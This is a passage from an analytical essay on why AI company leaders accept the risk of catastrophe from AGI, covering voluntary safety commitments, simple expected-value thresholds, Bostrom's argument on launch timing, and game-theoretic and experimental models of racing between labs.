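Some employees have made larger sacrifices, relative to their wealth, than any of the leaders. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an exit agreement and so risked losing shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He kept his shares because OpenAI said, after journalists reported on the agreements, that it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but he could not have known that when he refused. He told Mills that staff at the companies still invite him to speak and keep asking themselves whether they are "the good guys".

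Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, about two months before its shares began trading. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly. Employees who leave usually lose their unvested shares, so he probably gave up some money, though the amount is less clear than in Kokotajlo's case. He also chose a time when he could expect the most public attention.

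Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he believed the company was trying its best, and he stayed. The two men had much the same fear but acted in opposite ways, so a leader's choice to keep building does not show that he thinks the danger is small.

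### Scoring the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, uses a detailed checklist to score 16 companies on public evidence that they kept eight promises made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero. However, the method rewards disclosure, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public.

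The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers company practices more broadly. The December 2025 edition grades each company using evidence on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and DeepSeek a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep superintelligence under control. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, so it is not neutral about the industry, although independent experts assign the grades from the evidence it collects.

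Neither study measures what a company had to give up to keep a promise, which matters most for judging motives. The White House list does not include OpenAI's most expensive safety promise. In July 2023 the company said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received anything close to that, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Safety work and products needed the same computers, and OpenAI gave priority to products, even though it could have kept its promise without any agreement with rivals.

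Google DeepMind broke a promise that was easier to keep. It released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but didn't publish a report on the model's safety until weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of violating the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Hassabis had long argued against moving fast, but he does not have the final word on Google's releases, so the delay is weaker evidence of his priorities than a similar delay at Meta or xAI would be of Zuckerberg's or Musk's.

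### Which motives these episodes can separate

Amodei held back Claude in 2022 and refused the Pentagon in 2026, so money alone does not explain his record well. Concern for safety alone is a poor explanation of Musk's record, because he released Grok 4 with less evidence of testing than his rivals usually provided. The main evidence that safety was not OpenAI's first priority is the computing power that its safety team did not get. This is evidence about the company, and Altman, Brockman and the executives who allocated the computers may not be equally responsible.

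The episodes are much less useful for telling fear of the technology apart from the fear of losing that Cowen emphasises, because no leader has yet had the chance to accept a binding limit that would leave a distrusted rival ahead. A law like the one Amodei proposes could test the American leaders in this way if it took effect while one of their companies was behind. Liang has faced even fewer public tests than they have, since DeepSeek signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the accord.

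## How the gamble looks from a leader's own position

The leaders' conduct is hard to interpret because they have rivals, so it helps to start with a leader who has none. Suppose he can choose whether to build AGI, nobody else will build it if he doesn't, and he cares only about his own future. A short calculation shows how much danger he should accept and how that amount depends on what he wants.

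### A rule for one decision-maker

Let the rest of his life without AGI be worth 1 to him. If he builds AGI and it goes well, his life is worth S. If it goes badly, everyone dies, which is worth 0. Call the chance of that catastrophe p. On average, building is worth (1 − p) × S to him, so it pays when:

(1 − p) × S > 1, or equivalently p < 1 − 1/S.

Someone whose life would become a quarter better has an S of 1.25 and accepts a risk of up to 20 per cent. Someone whose life would become twice as good has an S of 2 and accepts up to 50 per cent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit the "Faust parameter", and *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* connects it to economists' work on the question. If the actual risk is 30 per cent, a leader with an S of 2 builds the AI, while a member of the public with an S of 1.25 would rather the leader didn't, although both have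 the same chance of dying.

In *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, Mironov (2026) imagines a button that has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise brings prosperity. For a chief executive whose company controls the AGI, he argues, much of the prize is the chance to become "God Emperor of Earth". An ordinary person runs the same risk for a much smaller prize. Mironov describes an incentive but offers no evidence that any particular leader wants such power.

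A modest private advantage, such as fame or a say in how people use the technology, is enough to make a leader's interests differ greatly from the public's, even if he has no wish to rule the world. An increase in S from 1.1 to 1.5 raises the acceptable risk from 9 to 33 per cent, whereas an increase from 10 to 20 raises it only from 90 to 95 per cent.

Safety research can backfire when a leader accepts more risk than the public does. Suppose the risk is 60 per cent, and the public would accept 20 per cent and the leader 50. He doesn't build until researchers find a technique that cuts the risk to 40 per cent. He then goes ahead, and everyone faces a danger they would otherwise have avoided. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calls this a "risk compensation effect". In his model, safety work reduces the danger of AGI by 10 per cent a year, while humanity faces a 0.1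 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Humanity should launch AGI once the risk of doing so falls to about 1 per cent. A government that put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1 per cent would launch when the AGI risk was about 9 per cent.

### What another billion is worth

Extra money usually matters less to people the more they have. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's money adds the same amount of well-being, which they call logarithmic (log) utility. On this assumption, another billion would give a founder with $20 billion about 7 per cent of the well-being added by a doubling. The same billion would give someone with $1 million the equivalent of almost ten doublings, or about 140 times the founder's benefit.

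In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) applies this idea to extinction. He supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone at the outset. The risk society should accept depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra money declines as people get richer. The limit is 35 per cent when γ is about 1 (nearly logarithmic utility), 4.9 per cent when it is about 2, and 1.9 per cent when it is about 3. When γ is above 1, even infinite spending cannot raise a person's well-being past a ceiling.

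Jones bases one input on data. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. With a γ of 2, this puts the average American at 6 on a scale where infinite spending would reach only 7. Someone who spends a thousand times the average is already at 6.999. In return for unlimited spending, he should therefore accept a risk of at most:

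1 − 6.999/7 ≈ 0.014 per cent, or about 1 in 7,000.

A billionaire who cared only about what he could buy should therefore be extremely cautious, but this result depends heavily on γ. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post, puts the measured value at around 1.5, which would raise his limit to about 0.8 per cent. With log utility, he would accept a risk of about 15 per cent for only a tenfold increase in spending. In a 2025 presentation, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones wonders in passing whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse", which would put them nearer the logarithmic case, but he gives no data on them.

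People also want money for reasons other than spending it. A founder may want his company to be worth more than a rival's, and he can care about that as much with $20 billion as with $20 million. If greed affects these leaders' decisions about extinction risk, it is probably greed for rank or control, because they can already buy almost anything.

### Giving the money away

A promise to give most of a fortune away seems to weaken the financial motive, but it can remove the caution that comes with diminishing returns. Suppose a founder has $20 billion in shares. Rushing out a product would leave them worth either $45 billion or $5 billion, with equal chances, so the average is $25 billion. A founder with log utility who keeps everything would value this gamble the same as a certain:

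√(45 × 5) = $15 billion.

He would turn it down. Now suppose he has pledged 80 per cent to charity, as Anthropic's founders have, and thinks mainly about the gift. If he values every dollar given equally, the pledge makes him willing to take the gamble, because the gift would average $20 billion, compared with a certain $16 billion if he declined.

A donor has some reason to value each dollar equally, because the need is usually so much larger than the gift that the last million dollars does nearly as much good as the first. This is only roughly true of a sum like $16 billion, which could fully fund the best opportunities in a small field.

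Extinction is different from a commercial loss because it kills the people the donor wants to help. The best charities can save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, another $16 billion would save 3.2 million people. An extra 0.04 per cent chance of killing eight billion people would kill as many on average. So a donor who counts lives consistently could take large risks with his company's value while accepting almost no extra risk of extinction in order to give more. To justify a greater risk of extinction, he would have to expect AGI itself to save a vast number of lives.

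### Age and the wish for a longer life

Mironov compares two futures for someone who cares only about his own life. In one, AGI arrives in 3 years and has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. In the other, a pause delays AGI for 15 years and the risk falls to 5 per cent. Either way, if AGI doesn't kill everyone, it has a 20 per cent chance of curing all illness, including ageing. He says he made these numbers up.

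Survival rates are not invented. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives the number of American men who would reach each age at the death rates of 2023. A man of 45 has a 98.8 per cent chance of living 3 more years and a 90.8 per cent chance of living 15. His chance of reaching a cure is therefore:

0.988 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 15.8 per cent if AGI comes early, and

0.908 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 17.3 per cent after the pause.

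| Man's age now | Alive in 3 years, ignoring AGI | Alive in 15 years, ignoring AGI | Reaches a cure if AGI comes early | Reaches a cure after the pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 99.3% | 95.8% | 15.9% | 18.2% |
| 45 | 98.8% | 90.8% | 15.8% | 17.3% |
| 55 | 97.6% | 81.3% | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| 75 | 89.2% | 30.4% | 14.3% | 5.8% |

On Mironov's numbers, men younger than about 54 are more likely to live long enough for a cure with the pause than without it. Brockman, Altman, Liang, Zuckerberg and Amodei are all between 39 and 43, and Hassabis is 50, so a selfish wish to live until a cure should make all six favour the pause. Musk, at 55, has almost exactly the same chance either way. Rich men also tend to live longer than average, which gives them more time to wait.

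The comparison leaves out the ordinary years of life that an early catastrophe would destroy. Including them makes the pause more attractive, even for the old. A man of 75 would then prefer early AGI only if the cure added more than about 19 years to the life he could otherwise expect.

However, the result depends heavily on how much the pause reduces the risk. If it cut the risk only from 20 to 15 per cent, the age at which early AGI becomes the better bet (again counting only the chance of a cure) would fall from about 54 to about 40. Most of the leaders would then be near or past that age. Whether a leader in his early forties has a selfish reason to hurry or to wait could therefore depend on how much he thinks safety research during a pause would lower the risk.

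A leader who wants a longer life can also pay for medical research directly, as Altman has done with Retro Biosciences. If that research succeeded without AGI, he could wait longer for AGI.

Fear of death is also a reason to spend money on safety. In his 2025 presentation, Jones values an American life at $10 million, so a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's economic output per person, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the danger and about how well spending reduces it. On average, people who cared nothing for future generations should spend about 8 per cent of GDP on reducing the risk from AI, though in a third of these simulations the best amount was zero. Modest concern for future generations raised the average to 18 per cent. Jones himself chose the ranges for the danger and the effect of spending.

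### Bostrom's case for existing people

A leader might hurry for other people's sake rather than his own. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the danger of extinction from AI, now compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart disease deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and every delay means some people die before a cure arrives.

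He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. S is therefore 1,400/40 = 35, and building increases life expectancy as long as the risk is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, S would be 1.5 and the limit would be 33 per cent.

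Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would no longer save enough expected life to make up for the people who would die during that year. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, his formula gives a wait of about eight months for a starting risk of 20 per cent and a little over nine years for one of 50 per cent. In both cases the risk at launch is still about 19 per cent. Waiting longer makes sense if people value distant years less than near ones. With a yearly discount of 3 per cent, the eight months become more than two and a half years.

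Bostrom finds that long waits are best only when the danger is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very fast, the work is soon done, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. He also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a system capable of AGI to study. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building such a system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before using it widely.

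This plan works only if a leader stops just when the prize is within reach. By the threshold rule, a leader with an S of 2 would stop for his own sake only if the risk were still above 50%, or if he expected a short delay to reduce it a lot. Bostrom himself warns that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom's argument also gives the leaders less personal reason to hurry than most people have. He says the old, sick and poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while healthy and comfortable people lose less by waiting. The leaders are rich, and most are in early middle age. He mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want AGI sooner, but leaves them out of his calculations. In a footnote he considers the opposite danger, that the people who control the launch might keep putting it off if they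 are always neither very old nor very sick, although he thinks competition would probably prevent this.

### Future generations and consent

Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today, which leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that this was the correct view, but thought it could be one part of a more complex one. A reader there found that even a little concern for the future changes the results greatly.

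If a risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 9 years and a launch when the risk is 32 per cent. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at 16 per cent. A leader who cared about humanity's long-term survival as well as today's patients would therefore accept much less risk.

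But concern for the future does not always favour delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that superintelligence might protect people from other threats, such as engineered diseases. Waiting lowers the danger from AI but leaves humanity exposed to those threats for longer. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is dangerous relative to other threats, and to increase it if AI is comparatively safe.

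Other critics object to treating longer life as nearly all that existing people want. In the online discussion, Jan Kulveit and others argued that people also want their children to survive and the world not to end. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives, but thinks it roughly cancels out because the young also want their parents to live. He also replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. This is true, but a person can care less about future people and still think it would be terrible if there were none.

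One reader turned the 97 per cent limit into a different offer, in which 97 per cent of people die now so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Under Bostrom's simple rule, this is equivalent to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, but most people would find the offer monstrous. This is a strong objection to using the rule as a guide to policy, though Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The rule can also allow too much risk because it treats death as the worst outcome. Several readers feared that a few powerful people might use AI to enslave everyone else. If that outcome is as bad as ordinary life is good, it is worth −1, compared with 0 for death, and someone with an S of 2 should accept a risk of at most a third instead of a half.

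Haggstrom's main objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. The head of an AI company would be taking a risk for everyone, without the agreement a heart patient gives before surgery. Haggstrom accepts that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. No company has a way of asking them, and a leader who was sure he was acting for their benefit might not think he needed to.

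Haggstrom also worries that Bostrom's argument will encourage Amodei, who he believes is motivated more by glory and ambition than by money. He infers this motive largely from the heroic tone of Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", but an author can write a stirring final paragraph without wanting glory. Haggstrom also gives no evidence that Amodei has relied on Bostrom's paper.

### Measured and invented inputs

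The calculations combine good data with guesses, and the guesses usually matter more.

| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival by age | 90.8% of men of 45 reach 60 | measured, from US death rates in 2023 |
| Value of a year of life | about six times yearly consumption | estimated from what Americans pay to avoid danger |
| How fast extra money loses value | γ of 1 to 3 | a range Jones chose; estimates vary |
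| Life expectancy after success | 1,400 years | calculated from real death rates of young adults, but assumes that AI stops ageing |
| Growth with advanced AI | 10% a year | assumed by Jones, who calls it extraordinarily rapid |
| Risk with and without a pause | 5% and 20% | invented by Mironov |
| A leader's S | 1.25 or 2 | invented to illustrate the rule |

The leaders have at least given their own estimates of the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20 per cent, and also cites Amodei's 25 per cent, which may include disasters that people would survive. Treating both figures as the chance of an outcome worth 0, one can reverse the rule to find the smallest prize that would justify building alone:

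1/(1 − 0.20) = 1.25 for Musk, and 1/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33 for Amodei.

A person could reach either number without wanting to rule the world. He could reach 1.33 by expecting better health and more interesting work, or by caring about patients whom AI might cure. A leader who builds despite a 25 per cent risk may therefore have ordinary hopes. He may also doubt that holding back would give him a safe life without AGI, because a rival could build it anyway.

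## Models of the race between companies, and experiments with people

A leader whose rival may build AGI anyway can have good reason to build something that he wishes nobody would build.

### Adding a rival to the sum

Suppose, as before, that the rest of a leader's life is worth 1 to him without AGI. A successful AGI would make it worth 1.25 whoever built it, so he gains nothing personally from being first. He thinks his own project has a 25 per cent chance (p) of killing everyone and his rival's a 35 per cent chance (q).

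| Who builds AGI | Value to the leader |
| --- | --- |
| nobody | 1 |
| the leader | 0.75 × 1.25 ≈ 0.94 |
| the rival | 0.65 × 1.25 ≈ 0.81 |

He would prefer that nobody built it. But if he is sure that the rival will, he does better to build it first, and this holds whenever p is below q, however large both are. With these numbers, he should build it even if he isn't sure, as long as he sees more than a one in three chance that the rival otherwise would.

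If two rival leaders each believe their own project is safer than the other's by 10 percentage points, both build, although both would rather that neither did. Neither leader in this example is greedy or wants power, so mutual distrust is enough to start a race.

A selfish prize changes the result in one important way. If being first would make the leader's life worth 2 instead of 1.25, he should build at any risk below:

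1 − (0.65 × 1.25)/2 ≈ 59 per cent.

He would then race even against a rival he considered much safer than himself. A leader who raced only out of distrust would stop competing with such a rival, as OpenAI promised to do in its charter.

The argument from distrust also assumes that building first stops the rival. If both companies build AGI and either system could kill everyone, the chance of surviving both is 0.75 × 0.65, or 49 per cent, which is worse than letting the rival build alone. A distrustful leader therefore needs a reason to think his lead will delay the rival or make the rival's system safer. The release of ChatGPT instead led Google to speed up its work on AI.

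### How much each side minds losing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, which depends on luck, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

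Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the reduction divided by μ, the range of possible capabilities. Winning instead of losing to someone else is worth s × e. But the reduction also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

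(s × e)/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n).

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The table shows the results of this formula, and of the corresponding one for teams that know everyone's capability, for μ = 1. At that value, a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as by moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability | Disaster if everybody knows |
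| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

A leader's enmity may come from vanity, a desire for control or a belief that the winner will misuse the technology. Musk's 2016 email about DeepMind suggests high enmity towards Hassabis, but it doesn't show which of these motives lay behind it. In this model, the risk of disaster depends on how bad losing seems compared with a catastrophe, not on why losing seems bad.

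Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are. A team has the most to gain from taking a risk when it knows a rival is close behind, though it can be careful if it knows it is far ahead. This result depends on the teams choosing their level of safety only once, so they cannot respond when a rival cuts corners or reward one that holds back.

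### When fear of the danger makes people hurry

It seems natural that a larger catastrophe should make everyone more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a close race it doesn't. Two states are ready to deploy AGI, which is worth V to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying costs I. The AGI is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, both states suffer a loss of D. The two options are then worth:

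deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the other go first: −(1 − π)D.

The expected catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Suppose π is 80 per cent, I is 1 and D is 100. Each state will try to deploy first once V is above 1.25, although deployment is worthwhile only above 26.25 if the expected catastrophe is counted. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it grows as D grows. A nuclear stand-off differs because a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive.

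Tan then lets each state believe that it is safer than the other. This adds a "saviour premium" to the value of going first, equal to D multiplied by the supposed difference in safety. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 80 per cent and its rival's with probability 70 per cent, the premium is:

100 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 10.

Since deploying lowers its payoff by only 1, the state would go first even if AGI had no economic value. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the premium would double. So the people most afraid of AGI would be in the greatest hurry to deploy it, if they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

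In a footnote, Tan gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of leaders who justify moving fast on the grounds that they are more careful than others. This is an inference from the reasons they have given in public. A theory about two states also fits companies only loosely, because a company that comes second can still sell its models, as several have done for years.

The cancellation also holds only if the rival is ready to deploy now. If the rival is a year away, a leader can use the year to make the system safer, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan accepts this and expects reliable inspection to calm the early part of a race. Near the end, inspection could have the opposite effect, because a state that learned it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system first.

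People can also make bad decisions without distrusting each other. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that when people all want the common good and each can act alone, the group will act more often than it should, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

For example, suppose six leaders agree that AGI is worth building only if the risk is below 20 per cent, and the true risk is 30 per cent. Their estimates are right on average but scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one leader then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking AGI safe enough. The chance that at least one of the six does is:

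1 − 0.84⁶ ≈ 65 per cent.

This overstates the problem for the real leaders. They read the same research and several of them used to work together, so their errors are probably similar. Musk's and Amodei's published estimates of the danger, 20 and 25 per cent, are also not especially optimistic. The curse better explains why a whole industry finds it hard to hold back, since anyone who disagrees with the rest can start a company.

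Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people give some weight to what the others would decide. They concede that history does not clearly support the principle, as a critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out. Many useful inventions went ahead despite most people's doubts. Giving everyone a veto would also create the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic person would then decide.

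### Three companies and a prize

These models show the direction of each motive's effect, but not how much faster a race would go. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to calculate that by modeling three identical companies through a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

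Each of the three companies decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. Faster development leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger. A catastrophe would wipe out all three companies. If they avoid one, each ends up with a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership that makes up half of the industry's final value.

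Gan measures how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a company accepted the delay. If the three companies decided together, they would lose only by receiving their money later, which costs them 0.25 per cent a month. They would therefore wait another month whenever that reduced the danger by at least 0.25 per cent. (Strictly, this is the hazard added up over the whole period, which is close to the probability of a catastrophe only when both are small.) A company that decides alone requires a far larger reduction:

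3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent.

The first part is three times the shared figure because of the hazard externality. A company that speeds up endangers its two rivals' businesses as well as its own, but it counts only its own loss, which is a third of the damage. The danger therefore has to be three times as great before the company will wait.

The second part is the contest effect, which is that each month of delay gives the company's two rivals a better chance of winning the prize. The 7.5 measures how strongly winning the prize depends on arriving early, and the 0.5 is the prize's share of the industry's value. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a company a year ahead of both rivals would win 55 per cent of the time instead of a third.

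The table compares four ways of running the race when racing has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and when it has a 25 per cent chance. The figures marked "about" follow from Gan's formulas and rounded results.

| How the companies decide | Takeoff, 75% scenario | Catastrophe, 75% scenario | Takeoff, 25% scenario | Catastrophe, 25% scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| each for itself | 18 months | 75% | 18 months | 25% |
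| each for itself, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 55 months | 12% | about 33 months | about 10% |
| each competes for the prize but counts its rivals' losses as its own | about 37 months | 33% | about 37 months | about 8% |
| one rule for all | 69 months | 6% | about 48 months | 4% |

Under the common rule in the 75 per cent scenario, the companies would use only 0.06 per cent of their computing power for capability research, compared with 50 per cent in the race. Computing power keeps doubling every six months, so they would still finish in under six years.

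The third row is the closest Gan's model comes to testing the effect of better motives. If every leader cared about the other companies' losses as much as his own, but still wanted to win, the risk in the first scenario would fall from 75 to 33 per cent. That is still more than five times the risk under a common rule. None of the rows counts the deaths of people outside the companies, so leaders who cared about the public would slow down further.

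The common rule is also the most profitable choice. By Gan's formula, the three companies together would be worth about 3.3 times as much under the rule as in a race in the first scenario, and about a fifth more in the second. A leader interested only in money should want a rule that binds everyone. Doctorow's theory that the companies want an agreement in order to raise profits could be true even if they are sincere about the danger, because a catastrophe would destroy their profits too.

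In Gan's model, adding companies to the race raises the risk of catastrophe. In the first scenario, the risk is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. This counts against starting another company to be more careful than the rest, as the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all did, unless the newcomer makes the others considerably safer.

Open publication would have the opposite effect. If every company published its discoveries immediately, no company could get ahead, and the industry would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and a discovery published in one country also helps rivals in another. Gan's result would apply to DeepSeek only if it and its rivals also shared the research behind their next models.

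### Why one company's restraint and the accord change little

Suppose one of the three companies follows the strict common rule while the other two remain free. In the first scenario, those two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if all three companies followed it.

Even that improvement comes mostly from the danger the cautious company no longer creates. If its rivals had not slowed at all, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent. The cautious company would also finish roughly four years after the others, which would reduce its chance of winning the prize from one in three to about one in eighty.

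The White House accord calls for audits but lets each company choose how fast to develop AI. In Gan's model, that speed depends on the losses a company ignores and the prize it hopes to win. Audits change neither, so the model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, even if the audits become compulsory. A voluntary promise to slow down would also fail, because each company would gain by breaking it.

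Audits could still make development safer. If every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk from racing would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Better safety would make speed less dangerous to the companies, so they would put all their remaining computing power into capability research and lose part of the benefit by going faster. The same share under a common rule would reduce the risk to 4 per cent.

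This prediction depends on its assumptions, and Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the racing companies would use half their computing power for research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce a race that fast, but not whether the contest between real companies is that strong.

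In the 25 per cent scenario, the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65 per cent in the other scenario. Both figures are averages, because the contest's share depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first. If racing carried a risk below about 12 per cent, impatience and the hazard externality alone would make the companies race at least as fast as Gan assumes, even with no prize to win.

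The companies in the model also choose one level of effort and keep to it for the whole period. Real companies can change their plans every week, and this difference may matter more than any of the model's numbers. The modeled companies also earn nothing from customers during the period, and the danger ends when the takeoff does.

### Companies that can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, while safety research advances steadily in the background. A catastrophe is possible only when the better model exceeds what safety research can handle, and it would end both companies' profits. The companies care only about profit, and no government or contract restrains them.

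They may still hold back. In the pattern the two economists call pacing, companies that are level stop at the safety limit and then advance only as fast as the limit does. If one gets ahead, it may go a certain distance beyond the limit, but then it waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. A company that breaks away gains a temporary lead, but the other races after it, and both may end up in more danger than before.

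Pacing works only if it is more profitable than racing for both companies. Suppose their profits would grow by 6 per cent a year if they raced and by 3 per cent if they kept to the speed of safety research. Pacing is then more profitable if racing carries a constant danger of more than about 3 per cent a year. This is only a minimum, because pacing also requires that neither company could gain by breaking away alone.

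Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies always race when the danger is low, and that only pacing is stable when it is high. At levels in between, either can happen, because each company will do what it expects its rival to do. A leader's distrust could then lead to a race even if both companies would earn more by pacing. Faster safety research and more patience also favour pacing.

In Gan's model, companies race despite a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, while in Fudenberg and Koh's they stop racing once the danger is high enough. The results differ mainly because Gan's companies cannot respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in this respect, but it assumes only two companies. An actual leader has to watch several, and a newcomer could take advantage of a pause in the race.

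Companies can also respond only to what they see their rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, pacing is harder to sustain when each company can hide its newest models for a time, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Evaluators embedded in a company could make it less risky for others to slow down if they told outsiders about its internal models early enough.

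Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information, but both conclusions can be right. Knowing that a rival is close behind is dangerous if a company can respond only by cutting safety, but useful if it can make its own restraint depend on its rival's.

A model of two countries in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also gives some hope. In it, a country that races and wins has an 85 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose the countries are evenly matched and a catastrophe is worth nothing to either. If racing alone would raise a country's chance of winning only from 50 to 57 per cent, it should choose a moratorium, however much it minds losing. If racing would raise the chance to 82 per cent, it should race if losing safely is worth at least about two-fifths less to it than winning. A country or company therefore has less reason to race when extra speed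 gives it only a small advantage.

### People in a simplified race

Real people may not behave like the decision-makers in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a race for money. They played in pairs, as two companies developing a technology, and the study analysed the choices of 338 of the participants.

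In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing what the other would do. Safe moved the player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself. For example, if one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth onwards it had a 20 per cent chance of ending. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

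The winner, but not the loser, might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. One who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at the higher maximum risk. They had also expected people's attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but players who preferred riskier gambles did not choose it more often.

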